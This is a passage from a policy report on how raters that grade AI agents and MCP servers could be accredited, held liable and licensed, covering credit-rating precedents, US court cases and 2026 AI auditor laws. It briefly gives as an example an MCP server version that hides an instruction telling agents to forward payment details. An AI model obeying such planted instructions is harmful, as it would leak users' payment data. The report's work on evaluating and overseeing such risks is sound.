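Raters pay for this supervision through fees. Small raters can use a lighter regime for up to three years, and the regulation exempts non-profits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes. Existing raters had until early November to apply, so it is too early to tell whether the rules work. The closest precedent is ESMA's supervision of credit raters. In 2019, ESMA fined Fitch €5.1 million for rating companies that had one of Fitch's large shareholders on their boards.

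The separation rule would do less for AI ratings than it seems to. A company that sells protection for MCP servers could move its rating business into a sister company, and the owners of both would still profit from alarming grades. A rater should therefore have to disclose what it and its owners sell.

### Accreditation

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess the organisations that test, inspect or certify other people's products. They use international standards, including ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies and 17065 for product certifiers. Assessors read an applicant's procedures, sample its files and watch its staff at work. They return regularly and repeat the full assessment at least every five years. If they find serious problems, they can suspend the accreditation or remove an activity from it.

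ISO/IEC 17020 is probably the standard that comes closest to fitting a rater of MCP servers. Its 2012 edition bars inspectors in the most independent category from designing, making, selling or maintaining the kind of item they inspect. It also requires someone who took no part in an inspection to approve the decision on an appeal. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that certify how a company manages its AI, but such a certificate doesn't show whether a particular agent resists attack.

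The rater pays for the assessors' time. If it needed 15 assessor days a year at $1,500 each, it would pay $22,500, and its staff would spend many more days writing down procedures. A company could afford this, but a team like SpiderRating's might struggle.

Official approval isn't enough to make a rater reliable. TÜV Rheinland, a certifier that worked under government designation, approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this during announced visits. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU rules now require certifiers to make unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

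The pollution auditors in Gujarat were also officially certified, but they still filed false reports. An accreditation scheme for AI raters should copy the rechecks that researchers added there. Each year, the assessor could pick 50 of a rater's published grades at random and have a laboratory the rater didn't choose repeat the tests.

Accreditation is the best of the three models for AI raters to start with, because it is cheap and doesn't need a new law. Registration with a government makes more sense once insurers or public buyers have to rely on a grade, since a bad rater could then harm people who never chose to trust it.

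### When a grade is an opinion

American courts generally treat a rating as a protected opinion if nobody could prove it true or false. In 1993 a Colorado school district hired two other firms to rate its bonds instead of Moody's. While the bonds were on sale, Moody's published an article that gave them a "negative outlook". Buyers withdrew, and the district claimed a loss of $769,000. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), an appeals court ruled for Moody's because the phrase was too vague to prove false. It warned that a rating based on specific false facts might not have the same protection.

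Courts have also dismissed a lawyer's suit over his score on the website Avvo and a suit by the software company ZL Technologies, which the research firm Gartner had ranked as a "niche" player. Both ratings depended on what the publisher chose to value.

Specific claims carry more legal risk. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting firm told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A former employee of the contractor had filed, and a 17-year-old working for the reporting firm had attributed the case to the contractor. The US Supreme Court let the contractor keep $350,000 in damages. Security raters make the same kind of mistake when they attribute a server to the wrong company.

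A security company's liability can depend on how it words its warnings. Malwarebytes flagged a competitor's software, and in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023) an appeals court held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims in that setting, while "potentially unwanted program" was an opinion. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so it didn't rule on whether the software was malicious.

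By this reasoning, a C for the furniture maker's catalogue server is mostly an opinion, since it depends on the weights the rater chose. "Version 2.4 contains a hidden instruction to forward payment details" and "we tested version 2.4" are factual claims. A rater's claims about itself also count as factual claims. When the US government sued S&P in 2013, S&P argued that its promises of objective, independent ratings were too general for anyone to rely on. The judge disagreed, and S&P later settled with the government and a group of states for $1.375 billion.

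Legal protection also depends on the size of the audience. The Supreme Court gave the bankruptcy report less protection partly because it went to five subscribers and concerned no public issue. In 2009 a New York judge refused to protect ratings that went only to a select group of investors. A public grade for an AI agent may therefore have more protection than a security rating sold privately.

### Who can sue

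The rated party can sue for defamation if a false factual claim damages its reputation. In the United States, a well-known company usually has to prove that the rater knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The volunteer behind the catalogue server might have to prove only carelessness. If the rater sells a competing product, the rated party can also sue for false advertising, as Malwarebytes' competitor did.

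A buyer can sue a rater whose grade is too generous. In Australia, local councils bought complex securities that S&P had rated AAA and lost most of their money. The bank that created the securities had paid for the rating, and the councils had no contract with S&P. The Federal Court still held S&P liable in *Bathurst Regional Council v. Local Government Financial Services* (2012), because no reasonably competent rater could have given that grade. An appeal failed in 2014. The same reasoning could apply to a rater that gives a payment server an A without testing whether it pays the right supplier.

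American buyers face more obstacles. California's public pension fund, CalPERS, sued S&P and Moody's over AAA ratings. They settled for $125 million and $130 million respectively, and no court decided whether they had been negligent. Buyers who pay for a rating have usually also signed a contract that limits what they can claim.

An insurer that relied on a wrong grade is in much the same position as a buyer who did the same. It can also pay a client's claim and then take over the client's right to sue the rater. Either way, it would have to show that the grade caused the loss, which is hard if the grade was one of 30 inputs to its pricing formula.

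### How lawsuits can silence critics

Too much liability can leave buyers with no ratings. Dodd-Frank removed a rule that had shielded credit raters from some lawsuits over grades quoted in sales documents for securities. In response, the large raters refused to let issuers quote their grades. Sales of some securities stalled because SEC rules required the documents to include ratings. Within days the SEC said it wouldn't enforce that requirement, and later extended the relief indefinitely.

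Small raters can't negotiate like this. In 2023 the publisher of Consortium News sued NewsGuard, which grades news websites for reliability, for $13 million, according to AllSides' *Media monitoring company NewsGuard sued for defamation, helping feds violate free-speech rights*. A university group or a volunteer might delete an accurate F rather than pay lawyers to defend it. A suit like MeetingTV's against Koi Security may be the only remedy for a company with a false label, but companies can use the threat of a suit just as effectively to remove accurate ones.

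California and many other states let a defendant ask a court early to dismiss a weak suit over speech on a public issue. If the defendant wins, the plaintiff often has to pay the defendant's legal fees. California's law doesn't protect some sales claims about competitors, so a scanner company that gives a rival's scanner an F may have to defend the whole case. This is another reason to have someone without a competing product assign the grades.

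A rater can reduce its risk of liability by keeping the evidence for each factual claim, separating those claims from the grade, and correcting mistakes quickly. Lawmakers should protect a rater from liability for honest mistakes that it corrects within a set time, but not if it keeps publishing a claim after seeing proof that the claim is false.

### Current proposals for AI evaluators

This was the position in the United States in early December 2026:

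| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July | Large developers of the most advanced models need a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September | The state will designate expert verifiers, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register from 1 January 2029 |
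| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted | Orders a study of independent verifiers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature | Voluntary pilot scheme |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, revised since July | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

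*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) covers the Illinois and California laws. Illinois has gone furthest. In July its law was the only American AI law that required outside audits, and it gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *SB 384* (2026) only asks a commission to evaluate whether a system of verifiers is feasible. In Connecticut, Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, announced the vote on the pilot.

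The enacted text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The state must write procedures for suspending verifiers, and these must take into account false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in the verifier's own cybersecurity. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

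In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the California standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Dropping this presumption was an improvement, because it would have made a certificate so valuable that developers had good reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

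The second California law has clearer sanctions. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and that the state can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, which would have been a better safeguard.

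Neither law would do much about a faulty public grade. Both define an audit as a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A rater that scans public MCP servers and publishes letter grades doesn't do this, so it wouldn't have to register, and the state couldn't remove it from the register.

The federal bills focus on far larger dangers than a bad payment. The original FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

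Its rule for verifiers is still worth copying. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out. A similar rule for AI ratings would punish a rater whose A-grade agents keep failing independent tests, but not one whose warnings buyers ignored.

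*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals, none of which is law. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verifiers, while SAFE would have the government do the testing.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but they set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will need a standard, and one candidate comes from AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. AVERI proposes four "assurance levels", from a short review to continuous checks that could detect a developer trying to deceive the auditor. No law requires developers to use these levels.

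### Objections to licensing

Licences could keep small evaluators out. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one investigation by the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of computing on credits that OpenAI had paid for. Few university groups could pay that without a developer's help. Registration adds to the cost. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the state's costs for an earlier version of the auditor registry at $5 million to $10 million a year. Split among 50 auditors, that would be $100,000 to $200,000 each. Regulators could instead charge each auditor a share of its revenue and use a pooled fund to pay for computing.

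The AI industry might also capture the regulator. Geller (2026), in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*, reports that respondents in a survey of 111 national security experts worried that the US government depends on the industry's expertise. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The standards might be unworkable without the engineers. However, the law doesn't guarantee a seat to buyers or insurers, who lose money when a grade is too generous. The state could add buyers and insurers without changing the law.

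Anthropic has proposed a further safeguard, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer behaved during the review. Developers would then have less to gain from choosing a friendly evaluator to keep concerns out of public view.

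The last objection is that laws are too slow. California's registry won't have to open until 2029, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argues that California is setting up its own regime while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law partly addresses this by requiring the state to align its criteria with existing standards and accept similar audits where practicable.

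Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't write one testing method into law. The Act would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. This would help the tests keep up with the models. But if developers can choose their verifier, they can pick a lenient one, so the scheme would also need random assignment or blind retests.

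### A checklist for judging a rater

Until a supervisor exists, buyers and insurers have to judge raters themselves, most easily by asking for documents. A rater that can't produce one of these documents may still be honest, but the buyer has to rely on the rater's own claim that it is.

| Question | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Does the grade apply to the system I would use? | The grade's record, with versions, hashes, permissions and an expiry date |
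| How often are its findings wrong? | A report of hand checks, with precision, estimated recall and sample sizes for each kind of finding |
| Can outsiders follow the method? | The published formula, with dated notices of every change |
| Do its grades predict harm? | A study by someone else, using grades fixed before the incidents |
| Does it correct mistakes? | The public log of disputes, with response times and outcomes |
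| Does it admit its own errors? | Its definition of a significant error and the notices it has published |
| Who pays it? | A breakdown of income, including free access and computing credits |
| What else do the rater and its owners sell? | A list of owners and their products |
| Do developers limit what it can publish? | Its access agreements with developers |
| Does anyone inspect it? | An accreditation certificate that covers this kind of grading, and the latest inspection report |
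| Can anyone punish it? | The supervisor's rules for suspension, and its past decisions |
| Could it pay for a serious mistake? | Its liability insurance certificate and the liability terms in its contracts |
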